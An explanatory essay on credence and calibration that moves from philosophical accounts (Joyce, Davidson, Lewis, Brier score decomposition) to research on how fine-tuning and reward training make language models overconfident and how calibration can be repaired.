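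One person can be better calibrated than another but less accurate. Suppose two of four propositions are true. Someone who gives 0.5 to all four is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 0.9 to the two true ones and 0.1 to the two false ones is closer to the truth about every proposition, but has a calibration error of 10 points, because 100% of the propositions given 0.9 are true and 0% of those given 0.1 are. If calibration were all that mattered, this second person ought to become less sure of the truths and more sure of the falsehoods. Joyce rejects calibration as a measure of accuracy because it creates incentives like this.

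Joyce also uses accuracy to give a different argument for the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to a proposition and 0.2 to its negation, which add up to only 0.8. Their Brier score, averaged over the two credences, is 0.10 if the proposition is true and 0.50 if it is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would have scored 0.09 and 0.49, which is better either way because lower scores are more accurate. Joyce proves that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* classes this reasoning as an epistemic version of dominance, the principle that one shouldn't choose an option when another is better however things turn out.

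The proof depends on which measures of accuracy are reasonable. Joyce requires, among other things, that only the truth of the propositions and the strength of the credences count. Someone might object that Kepler, who thought the earth's orbit was an ellipse, was closer to the truth than Copernicus, who thought it was a circle, even if they were equally confident. Strictly speaking, both were wrong, because the pull of the moon and the other planets disturbs the orbit. Joyce replies that Kepler's belief supported many other true beliefs, such as that the earth's distance from the sun varies with the seasons, so his beliefs were more accurate as a whole.

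If Joyce is right, calibration matters less than accuracy, but it still has its uses. Marc Lange defended a role for it in *Calibration and the Epistemological Role of Bayesian Conditionalization* (1999), where conditionalization is the rule for revising credences on new evidence. In everyday life, calibration can help us decide how far to trust other people. Dawid mentions a common suggestion that if it has rained on only 20% of the days when a forecaster said "30%", we should treat the next "30%" as 20%. We can do this without knowing anything about how the forecaster works. Correcting the forecaster's opinion for our own use doesn't mean denying that the forecaster has one.

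### Could matching frequencies be the function of credence?

Someone who still wants to build calibration into credence could claim that the function of credences is to match frequencies, and that a state without this function isn't a credence. This is a better option than requiring people to be well calibrated.

Van Fraassen comes close to this when he describes the aim of judgement as "to be a reliable indicator of actual frequencies". He is explaining what would make judging successful and doesn't offer this as a definition of credence, but the definition is a natural next step. The definition would explain why the device that prints random figures isn't overconfident, since its figures were never given the function of matching anything and so can't perform that function badly.

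However, things often perform their functions badly. A fuel gauge that reads three-quarters full when the tank is half empty is still a fuel gauge, and its reading is wrong because the gauge is there to show how much fuel is left. Things can even fail at their functions most of the time. The philosopher Ruth Millikan pointed out that very few sperm fertilise an egg, although that is their function. So even if the function of credences is to match frequencies, a person who is right only 70% of the time when they are 90% confident can still have credences that perform this function poorly.

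The defender can reply that functions depend on history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped it, which is why animals still have them. Perhaps states of confidence likewise have the function of matching frequencies only if they have matched them reasonably well in the past. This condition does involve calibration, but it concerns the history of a general capacity, which may go back to a person's ancestors or early learning, and it allows large errors now. If Gigerenzer and colleagues are right that confidence is better calibrated in everyday life than on quizzes, people could meet this condition and still be overconfident on quizzes.

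It is also doubtful that the function of confidence is to match frequencies. Confidence may have survived because it helps people decide what to do, and many decisions require only knowing which of two things is more likely. Errors in one direction may also do more harm than errors in the other. A smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast is a poor guide to how often there is a fire, but it is well designed, because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm. If credences are for guiding action, some miscalibration might not be a malfunction.

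Joyce mentions philosophers who hold that an attitude counts as an outright belief only if the person is committed to treating it as successful if it is true and unsuccessful if it is false. A similar condition on credence would be that the person accepts having their credence judged by its closeness to the truth. Overconfident people can easily meet this condition. For example, someone who was 90% sure that absinthe is a precious stone accepts the standard if they admit, on seeing the answer, that they were badly wrong.

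A more demanding condition would require people to expect to be calibrated. Someone could then be 90% sure of each of many answers only if they expected about 90% of them to be right. The rules of probability do require this of anyone who has such credences, but people break those rules. Gigerenzer's students expected some of their "certain" answers to be wrong, so unless they were using "100%" loosely, they had credences that they didn't expect to be well calibrated.

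## How inaccurate can a state be and still be a credence?

A state can be wrong much more often than it is right and still be a credence. There is probably no level of accuracy that every set of credences has to reach. More plausibly, credences have to respond to evidence in some way, but even this may hold only for people in general, not every individual.

Calibration experiments can't show how inaccurate a state can be and still be a credence, because the people in them are only moderately inaccurate. If someone is right 70% of the time when 90% sure, that shows credences can be off by 20 points, but it doesn't show they can be off by any amount. Some accuracy may still be required, just as a map of London can have a few streets in the wrong place but is hardly a map of London if its lines match no street there.

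The overconfident person is also right about many things the experimenter never asks about. To wonder whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, they have to know roughly what liqueurs and precious stones are. They also know that they are in a room answering questions, and they would change their mind about that if the evidence changed. An objector could say that we recognise their confidence about absinthe as a credence only because they have these other sensible opinions, and that without them we would have no reason to call the state confidence or to say that it was about absinthe.

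### The principle of charity

Interpretationism supports this objection. It is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make rational sense of its behaviour, and one of its main sources is the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson. In his example, a companion watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its smaller mast in a different place. The companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if they had a clear view, they more likely use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. We prefer this second reading because it gives them sensible beliefs.

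Philosophers call this policy the principle of charity. Jackman traces it to N. L. Wilson's proposal that a name refers to whatever individual makes the most of the speaker's statements true. Davidson applied the idea to speech and belief in general. He thought we can't understand other people at all unless we take them to be right about most things. In the essays collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he adds that we must find their thinking more or less coherent.

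Even if people must be right about most things, they need not be well calibrated. Someone who gets 30 quiz questions wrong may still have thousands of true beliefs about their home and work. "Most" is vague because it is unclear how to count beliefs, but the requirement allows for ordinary overconfidence and would exclude only someone who was wrong about nearly everything.

### True beliefs or reasonable ones

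Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) offers a more forgiving version of charity. Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves and everything that has ever reached his senses. From these facts we have to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis uses the case to ask how the physical facts about a person determine the mental ones, including how strongly the person believes things, rather than to propose a practical method.

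Lewis lists six principles that a solution should satisfy, and two matter most here. According to the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, ideally by making his actual choice the one with the highest expected utility. According to the principle of charity, Karl should believe what he ought to believe.

Lewis prefers a form of charity that allows for Karl's evidence, and even attributes to him the mistakes that we would have made with his evidence and training. More exactly, a single method of learning from experience should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. A cruder form of charity would give Karl our own beliefs wherever possible.

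This version allows much more miscalibration. If everyone Karl trusts has told him that tomatoes are poisonous, he should be nearly certain that they are. If the same people have lied to him about a thousand other things, he may be nearly certain of a thousand falsehoods.

Karl doesn't even have to learn from his evidence especially well. Lewis says "approximately" partly because people's training affects how they learn, and Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation. A person who generalises hastily will tend to be overconfident. Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that many critics misread Lewis as holding that the correct interpretation makes a person as rational as possible. Lewis thought our everyday understanding of people expects them to be only roughly rational, so an interpretation could be wrong because it made Karl too rational.

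Philosophers still disagree about what an interpreter should aim for. Dogramaci (2021) contrasts theories on which the correct interpretation maximises a person's true beliefs with theories on which it maximises their rationality. Siantonas (2023) proposes that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person is best disposed to know things. This view could also allow a lot of error, since someone with a good disposition to know things may be in a bad position to use it.

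Reasonableness seems a better guide than truth to what people believe. If a skilled liar convinces jurors that an innocent woman is guilty, we explain their belief by what they heard in court, and it would be perverse to attribute a truer belief to them instead.

### Three judges and a barometer

To see how far accuracy and credence can come apart, it helps to divide inaccuracy into parts. The Brier score is:

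Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of events, cᵢ is the probability that someone gives to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score has three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

miscalibration = Σ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ − aₖ)²

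resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

Group k contains the nₖ events to which the person gave the probability cₖ, aₖ is the proportion of these events that happened, and b is the base rate, the proportion of all the events that happened. Murphy called the first part "reliability", but *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) suggests "miscalibration" because smaller values are better. This part resembles calibration error but squares the gaps between cₖ and aₖ. Uncertainty is the score of someone who gives the base rate every time, so it depends on the events and not on the person judging them.

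Suppose it rains on half of all days in a distant town. A barometer there falls before 70% of wet days and 30% of dry ones, and otherwise rises. The chance of rain is therefore 70% after a fall and 30% after a rise. Three judges receive the reading every evening but never find out whether it rained.

The overconfident judge trusts the barometer too much, and says the chance of rain is 90% when it falls and 10% when it rises. The indifferent judge ignores it and always says 50%. The backwards judge thinks a rising barometer means rain, and so says 90% when it rises and 10% when it falls.

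| Judge | Rain after "90%" | Rain after "10%" | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 70% | 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Indifferent | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Backwards | 30% | 70% | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The overconfident judge gains as much from the barometer as they lose by trusting it too much, so they get the same score as the indifferent judge, who has perfect calibration and no resolution. A rule that credences must reach some minimum score would treat these two judges alike, even though only the overconfident judge has learned anything from the barometer.

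A person could even be perfectly calibrated without having any recognisable opinions. Someone who gave 50% to every proposition, including that an umbrella would keep them dry and that a door would open if they pushed it, would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of each proposition and its negation is true, so half of all propositions are true. But they would have no reason to carry the umbrella or push the door, and it is hard to see why their state would count as being 50% sure.

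Requiring a minimum score would also exclude many ordinary people from having credences. In *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989) gave general-knowledge questions with two possible answers to people in China, the United States and Japan. Someone who picked answers at random and always said "50%" would score 0.25. Only 71.0% of the Chinese participants, 63.6% of the Americans and 77.2% of the Japanese did better than that. If credences had to beat this score, more than a quarter of the participants would have had no credences about the questions. Some of them were probably unlucky, since the researchers scored each person on only a few dozen questions, but whether a person has credences shouldn't depend on luck.

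The same study contains a real case of similar scores with different causes. The Chinese and American participants had average scores of 0.226 and 0.220. The Chinese participants were typically overconfident by 13 points and the Americans by 7, but the Chinese participants made up for this by being better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Inverted credences or a misreading?

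Replacing every "90%" with 70% and every "10%" with 30% improves the overconfident judge's score from 0.25 to 0.21 without changing what the judge knows. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that in general the miscalibration part of the score is exactly the amount by which such relabelling lowers the score.

Relabelling also corrects the backwards judge's forecasts. If we replace "90%" with 30% and "10%" with 70%, their score falls from 0.57 to 0.21, the same as the overconfident judge's relabelled score. Both judges' forecasts depend entirely on the barometer, so they carry the same information and have the same resolution, even though one judge reads the barometer the wrong way round. A judge who said "90%" before every dry day and "10%" before every wet one would have the highest possible resolution, and relabelling would make their forecasts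 perfect.

Yates and colleagues also measure slope, which does reflect direction. Slope is a person's average stated probability when the event happens minus their average when it doesn't. The overconfident judge's slope is 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32, and the backwards judge's is −0.32. The typical participant in each country had a positive slope.

Perhaps, though, we have misread the backwards judge, and they think they are supposed to give the chance of a dry day. In that case, when they say "90%", they are 90% sure it will be dry, and it is dry on 70% of those days. They would then have the same credences as the overconfident judge.

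We can't determine which reading is correct from the forecasting record, because the numbers and the weather are the same on both. We also can't simply choose the reading with the better score, because if the principle of charity always required the most accurate reading, overconfidence would be impossible.

Davidson discusses a similar problem with words. A learner sees a bull and says "That's a cow". They may have mistaken the bull for a cow, or they may use "cow" for both. We can't tell which from that one remark, but if the learner also knows the word "udder", we can check whether they apply it to cows and not to bulls. We likewise have to look beyond the forecasts to interpret the backwards judge.

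Whenever the judge says "90%", we could offer them a bet that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. If they are 90% sure of rain, they should buy it, and they will lose an average of 20 cents each time. If they are 90% sure of a dry day, they should turn it down and ask to bet on dry weather instead. Their choices can therefore show which of the two they believe, even though both readings fit the forecasting record equally well.

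Choices alone don't settle what someone's credences are, because choices also depend on desires. Someone who is 90% sure of rain and wants to win money expects to gain 40 cents from the bet. Someone who is 10% sure of rain and wants equally strongly to lose money would value the bet just as highly. Lewis therefore needed assumptions about what people are likely to want. Elliott quotes his remark that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. A wish to lose money would usually show in other choices too, since the person could lose it more easily in other ways.

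Evidence can also help us tell the two kinds of judge apart. If we show them a correct guide to barometers, a judge who has been reading the instrument backwards should be embarrassed and reverse their forecasts, while one who has been giving the chance of dry weather will say they already knew that. Elliott argues that how a person would respond to different evidence is central to Lewis's account. Similarly, someone who never sees a clown can still be afraid of clowns, because they would run away if they saw one.

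If the judge buys the bets and would reverse the forecasts, they really have inverted credences. They are 90% sure of rain on days when it rains only 30% of the time. This is a counterexample to the requirement that a believer be right more often when more confident, at least if the requirement applies to each subject separately.

### Misleading evidence, delusion and deception

The backwards judge may not even have been unreasonable. Suppose that they learned about barometers from a manual with a misprint, which told them that the instrument rises before 90% of wet days and before 10% of dry ones. Given that half of all days are wet, they should reason like this:

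P(rain | rise) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The calculation is correct. The only errors are in the two figures from the manual, which the judge had no reason to doubt. Under Lewis's version of charity, we should therefore attribute the inverted credences.

A lasting delusion is harder to explain in this way. A man might be convinced for years that his neighbours are poisoning his food. Laboratory tests don't persuade him, because he thinks the neighbours have bribed the laboratory. But he throws away meals and changes his locks, which makes sense only if he is confident about the poison. So a credence can survive almost any evidence against it.

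The man still responds to evidence about most other things. He notices when the locksmith is closed, and he knows that a new lock will keep out someone with the old key. A defender of the background requirement can therefore accept that the man has a credence about the poison.

In the next case, a woman responds to evidence but many of her opinions are false. Scientists kidnap her in her sleep and connect her brain to a computer that gives her the experience of an ordinary day. She is confident that she has eaten breakfast, that it is raining and that her brother has just phoned, but none of this is true. The scientists could even arrange for her to be wrong most often about the events she is surest of. Yet her opinions change sensibly with what she seems to see and hear, and they guide what she tries to do. She still seems to have credences about her day, because otherwise she would have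 lost them overnight without noticing any difference.

She keeps many true beliefs from her earlier life. If the scientists had connected her at birth, she would have far fewer, and Lewis's and Davidson's accounts differ on that case. Lewis's principle of charity seems to allow a thinker to be reasonably mistaken all her life. Davidson holds that our simplest beliefs get their content from the things that normally cause them, and only when other people respond to the same things. On this view, a thinker who had never shared an environment with anyone would have no beliefs about rain or breakfast, rather than mostly false ones.

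That conclusion is hard to accept if her inner life is just like ours, but Davidson has a reason for it. It is unclear why any of her thoughts would count as being about rain if neither she nor anyone she had dealt with had ever come across rain. This reason concerns what her thoughts are about, and it doesn't set a level of accuracy that they must reach once they are about something.

### The least that credence could require

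People who disagree about whether credences need a link with truth might still agree on the weaker requirement that most of a thinker's credences can change in response to evidence, in a way that makes some sense, and help explain what the thinker does.

A thinker can meet this requirement however often they are wrong, and even if evidence changes their credences by the wrong amount. The overconfident judge moves from 50% to 90% when the barometer supports only 70%, which is too far but in the right direction. The backwards judge moves in the wrong direction, but we can understand why. The kidnapped woman and the man with the delusion also meet the requirement, because most of their opinions respond to what they see and hear. A device that prints random confidence figures doesn't meet it, because nothing the device detects affects the figures and it does nothing with them.

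Even this may be too much to ask of every individual. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says that he had originally stated the problem too individualistically, and he compares people with mass-produced calculators. A physical state counts as storing a particular number because of what that state does in calculators of the same model. If a fault stopped the state from doing its usual job in one calculator, we would still say that the calculator had the number stored. In the same way, Karl might believe that he is a fool because he is in the state that normally plays the role of that belief in other people, even if nothing in his own behaviour suggests it.

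Elliott connects this with two of Lewis's other cases, a person who is totally paralysed and a brain cut off from its body. Neither can act, and the brain no longer receives sensory input. Similarly, if a stroke left a woman unable to move or take in anything new, it would be rash to say she was no longer confident of her own name.

Lewis insists that such cases must be exceptions. A belief could fail to play its normal role in Karl, but not in nearly everyone. Belief is then tied to evidence and action across the kind Karl belongs to rather than in each individual, so what Karl believes depends partly on what happens in other people. Lewis admits that this is uncomfortable, because our mental states don't seem to depend on other people, and that it may be unclear which kind is relevant.

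For the woman who had the stroke, we could avoid this by looking at her own past. Her confidence in her name once responded to evidence and guided what she did, and the state may not have changed since. But someone who had never responded to evidence or acted on anything would have no such past. We would then have to rely on other people, as Lewis does, or accept that nothing makes that person's state a credence.

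## What does fine-tuning do to a language model's calibration?

Fine-tuning usually makes a language model's calibration worse, mainly by making the model overconfident. It seems to do less harm to how the model ranks its answers by confidence, so fine-tuned models still tend to be right more often when they are more confident. How much calibration worsens depends on how researchers measure confidence, and further training can repair much of the damage.

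### The early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They used multiple-choice questions with lettered options and took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated, and seeing a few example questions with answers improved their calibration further. Replacing an option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

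The same researchers briefly tested models fine-tuned on human ratings. These looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment to all their probabilities made them fairly well calibrated on several tests.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes a similar contrast. The base version of GPT-4 was "highly calibrated" on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but fine-tuning raised its calibration error from 0.7 percentage points to 7.4.

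In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that when they asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude how confident they were, the models' answers were usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. So a model may still give a reasonable estimate of its confidence even if its token probabilities are poorly calibrated.

### Calibration over meanings

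Multiple-choice questions are convenient for measuring calibration because a single token is a complete answer. With an open question such as "What is the capital of France?", a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability it assigns to that answer is split among different wordings.

Nakkiran and colleagues get around this by having a model answer the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning. If 70 out of 100 answers amount to "Paris", they count the model as answering Paris with 70% confidence.

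The researchers tested base and fine-tuned versions of models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models answered four sets of questions in a single word, in a sentence, or after writing out their reasoning. Only base models answering in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated.

Base models are surprisingly well calibrated about meanings, given that nobody trains them to be. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that when a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would then predict text better if it moved some probability away from such answers. Training rewards better prediction, so it should already have made any improvement this easy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest, but the experiments fit it.

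A model can make this correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. It often can't do so when it reasons first, which would explain why even base models lose their calibration when they write out their reasoning.

### Which part of fine-tuning does the damage

Developers usually fine-tune a model in several stages. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Olmo 2, an open model, that its developers had saved after different stages and released. They asked each version general-knowledge questions and used the average probability of the tokens in its answer as its confidence. All the fine-tuned versions were worse calibrated than the base model, so the problem isn't specific to one training method.

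Fine-tuned models also usually receive questions in a chat format, which marks each piece of text as coming from the user or from the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of this format from the effect of the training. They measured calibration error on MMLU, using the token probabilities of all four options, with these results in percentage points:

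| Model | Base | Fine-tuned, no chat format | Fine-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Fine-tuning caused most of the loss of calibration, and the chat format added a little. In each family, the smaller model's calibration worsened more. The models still became more accurate, answering about 68% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 73% after. Either they had gained knowledge or they had become better at expressing it.

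Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed each fine-tuned model a question and a proposed answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The wording of the answer was always the same, but the chat format marked it as either the user's or the model's own. Models were more confident in answers marked as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Their calibration error was 10 to 26 points higher for those answers.

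The researchers marked each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three quarters of the answers marked this way were wrong. A little extra confidence might have been reasonable if they had marked only the answers the model actually gave, because an answer from a model that is usually right is more likely to be correct.

In these tests, verbal confidence was much worse calibrated than token probabilities, which seems to contradict Tian and colleagues. Part of the reason is probably that models tend to state high percentages, which hurts calibration more when most of their answers are wrong. Base models also had this problem. The larger Gemma base model had a calibration error of 52 points when asked for a percentage, compared with 10 when the researchers used the token probabilities of its answers. The good calibration of base models therefore applies mostly to their token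 probabilities, and they may do badly when asked how sure they are.

### Why rewards concentrate probability on one answer

Suppose a model is often asked a kind of question with two possible answers, A and B. A is right 70% of the time, and nothing in the questions indicates when B is right instead. Let *q* be the probability the model assigns to A.

In its original training, the model receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If that text is always the right answer, then:

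average penalty = −0.7 × ln(*q*) − 0.3 × ln(1 − *q*)

The penalty is 0.61 when *q* is 0.7 and 1.39 when *q* is 0.99. It is lowest at exactly 0.7, so this training pushes the model towards good calibration.

Now suppose that developers fine-tune the model with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one:

average reward = 0.7 × *q* + 0.3 × (1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4 × *q*

The reward is 0.58 when *q* is 0.7 and keeps rising to 0.7 when *q* is 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards always answering A, although A is right no more often than before.

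In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) give this kind of explanation for why models trained on rewards are overconfident. The usual methods keep each change to the model small, but they make many changes. Each one moves probability towards outputs that earned more than the average reward, so the model can become nearly certain of an output that has only a slight advantage.

Preference training can have the same effect. In one common method, direct preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of replies in which a rater preferred one. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. If only one rater has judged a pair, training can always reduce the loss slightly by widening the gap, and the method doesn't tie the resulting probability to how often such replies are correct.

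Someone taking a quiz who thinks A is 70% likely to be the right answer should answer A every time, not 70% of the time. But the probability that they will say "A" then no longer measures how confident they are in it. This matters for whether a fine-tuned model's token probabilities can be its credences.

Human ratings can also inflate the confidence a model expresses in words. Developers often train a second model to predict these ratings and use its scores as the reward. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe research by Leng and others showing that these scoring models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct.

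A fine-tuned model can concentrate its probability on one answer even when no single answer is right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite an experiment in which a fine-tuned Llama 2 model put over 60% of its probability on "5" when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. They also describe models that are told a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads and can repeat that figure, but simulate tosses with probabilities that don't match it.

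### What can survive the damage

A model can become badly calibrated without losing any information about which answers are more likely to be right. Log-odds help explain how. If something has probability *p*, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds.

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers questions with two options, and its confidence is 99% on some, 95% on others and 80% on the rest. We divide all the log-odds by 3.5 and convert them back into probabilities:

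| Original confidence | Log-odds | Log-odds / 3.5 | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.31 | 79% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.84 | 70% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.40 | 60% |

If the model was right on 79%, 70% and 60% of these questions, it was overconfident by 20 to 25 points before the change and is well calibrated after it. The order stays the same, since the answers that had 99% confidence were the most likely to be right and still have the highest confidence. If fine-tuning had done the reverse and multiplied the log-odds of a well-calibrated base model by 3.5, it would have ruined the model's calibration without changing the order.

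Dividing log-odds by a constant in this way is called temperature scaling. Kadavath and colleagues applied it to their fine-tuned models, and it worked fairly well, which suggests that much of the miscalibration in those models was of this simple kind.

Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/3.5 and then rescales the results to add up to 1. This keeps the order of the options within each question, but with more than two options it can change the order across questions. For example, a model might give 90%, 10%, 0% and 0% to the four options on one question, and 91%, 3%, 3% and 3% on another. Scaling lowers its confidence in its top answer from 90% to 65% on the first question, but from 91% to 47% on the second, because small probabilities grow the most proportionally and the second question has three of them.

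Real fine-tuned models still tend to be more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. Xie and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, a statistic called AUROC. It is 50% if confidence carries no information about correctness and 100% if it separates right from wrong perfectly. Five fine-tuned models had average AUROCs between 75% and 81% across seven tests, although their average calibration errors ranged from 11 to 26 points.

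### Repairing calibration

Temperature scaling needs a set of questions with known answers to find the right constant. Tan and colleagues avoid needing these questions by using the base model. They feed it the fine-tuned model's answer and take the average probability it gives to the words of that answer. On general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA collection, this cut calibration error from 17 points to 3 for a Llama model, from 34 to 11 for a Qwen model and from 21 to 3 for Olmo 2. It worked less well on Natural Questions, where errors of 23 to 32 points remained.

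This gives users better numbers without changing the fine-tuned model, as in the earlier case of treating a forecaster's "30%" as 20% because of their record. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest marking an answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This also requires no training, but it does change the model's output.

Xie and colleagues took a small Qwen model that had already gone through reward training and trained it further to predict correct answers, including whether its own answers were right. Its average calibration error fell from 16.3 points to 3.4, and its AUROC rose from 81% to 88%. For the mathematics and trivia questions, they trained the model on its own correct answers. Its accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose from 92.5% to 94.6% with this training data, but fell to 83.1% without it.

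Another approach is to change the reward. Damani and colleagues found that right-or-wrong rewards often damage calibration. They have the model state its confidence, and they add a Brier score for that confidence to the reward. A model that expects to be right 70% of the time then does best by saying "70%". So reward training produces overconfidence when the reward doesn't depend on confidence, but it doesn't have to.

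### How models compare with people

Michael and colleagues asked 11 fine-tuned models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, to state their confidence in their answers to six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. Juslin and colleagues found the same average overconfidence, 9 points, in people answering two-choice questions. The match is partly a coincidence, since either figure would change with a different choice of questions. For example, the models were overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school entrance tests but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

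To study the effect of difficulty more carefully, Michael and colleagues designed a test about life expectancy, called LifeEval. The model learns a person's sex and that they have reached a certain age. It guesses the age at which they will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers then work out the real probability from official US life tables:

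probability = Σ (chance of living to age *i*) × (chance of then dying at age *i*)

The sum covers every age in the range, and the chance of living to each age depends on the person's sex and current age.

This design avoids two problems with the experiments on people. No quiz writers picked the questions for their surprising answers, so the questions can't be unusually misleading. Luck also can't make a question look hard, because the researchers compare confidence with a known probability instead of a single outcome.

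The models still showed a hard-easy effect. When their guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Random error in their reported confidence could explain some of this, as it can with people.

The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Michael and colleagues measured how quickly overconfidence grew as questions became harder. On their scale, 0 means confidence falls as fast as the best achievable chance of success, and 1 means roughly that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17. The six others averaged 0.73, and one of those six, Claude Haiku 3, scored almost exactly 1.

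On Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 500-question test, untrained people's confidence rose 37% as much as their accuracy, and experts' confidence rose 60% as much, which would be roughly 0.63 and 0.40 on this scale. By this rough comparison, the ordinary chat models adjusted to difficulty slightly less than untrained people did, and the reasoning models adjusted more than the experts. But the models had an easier task, because they could read in the life-expectancy question how close the guess had to be, whereas people taking a quiz have to work out for themselves which questions are hard.

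The reasoning models were also fine-tuned, yet their calibration error on this test averaged 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the others. So fine-tuned models can give well-calibrated verbal confidence, at least when they can calculate the probability. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the life tables in training, which would have made the calculation easier.

Another comparison was less favourable to models. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and a Llama 3 model on science questions at high-school, college and expert level, and compared the results with Moore and Healy's data on people. The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. When GPT-4o gave its confidence along with each answer, its calibration error was 3 points on high-school biology, where it got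 95% right, and 49 points on expert chemistry, where it got 35% right.

Xu and colleagues reduced the error on expert chemistry to 16 points by asking GPT-4o, in a separate request, how many of ten questions it could answer correctly. They also found that models gave lower confidence estimates when told to answer as a layman than when told to answer as an expert, though their accuracy hardly changed. A model's confidence estimates evidently depend partly on the role it is playing.

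### Models released in 2026

These comparisons use models that are now old, and developers publish little about the calibration of newer ones. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) looked at reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Outside researchers have tested some recent models, but only after fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much fine-tuning changed the models' calibration.

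ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were about physical situations or arithmetic, while others were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had Brier scores of 0.103, where lower is better. Someone guessing at random and always saying "25%" would expect a score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test. Not all the errors were in the direction of overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

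A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and the volunteer got only 70.5% of the questions right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7%. If each had always stated their overall accuracy as their confidence, the volunteer would have scored about 0.21 and Gemini about 0.14. The volunteer improved on that by about 0.10 and Gemini by only about 0.04, so the volunteer's confidence was more informative about which answers were right. We can't infer much about people in general from one volunteer, though.

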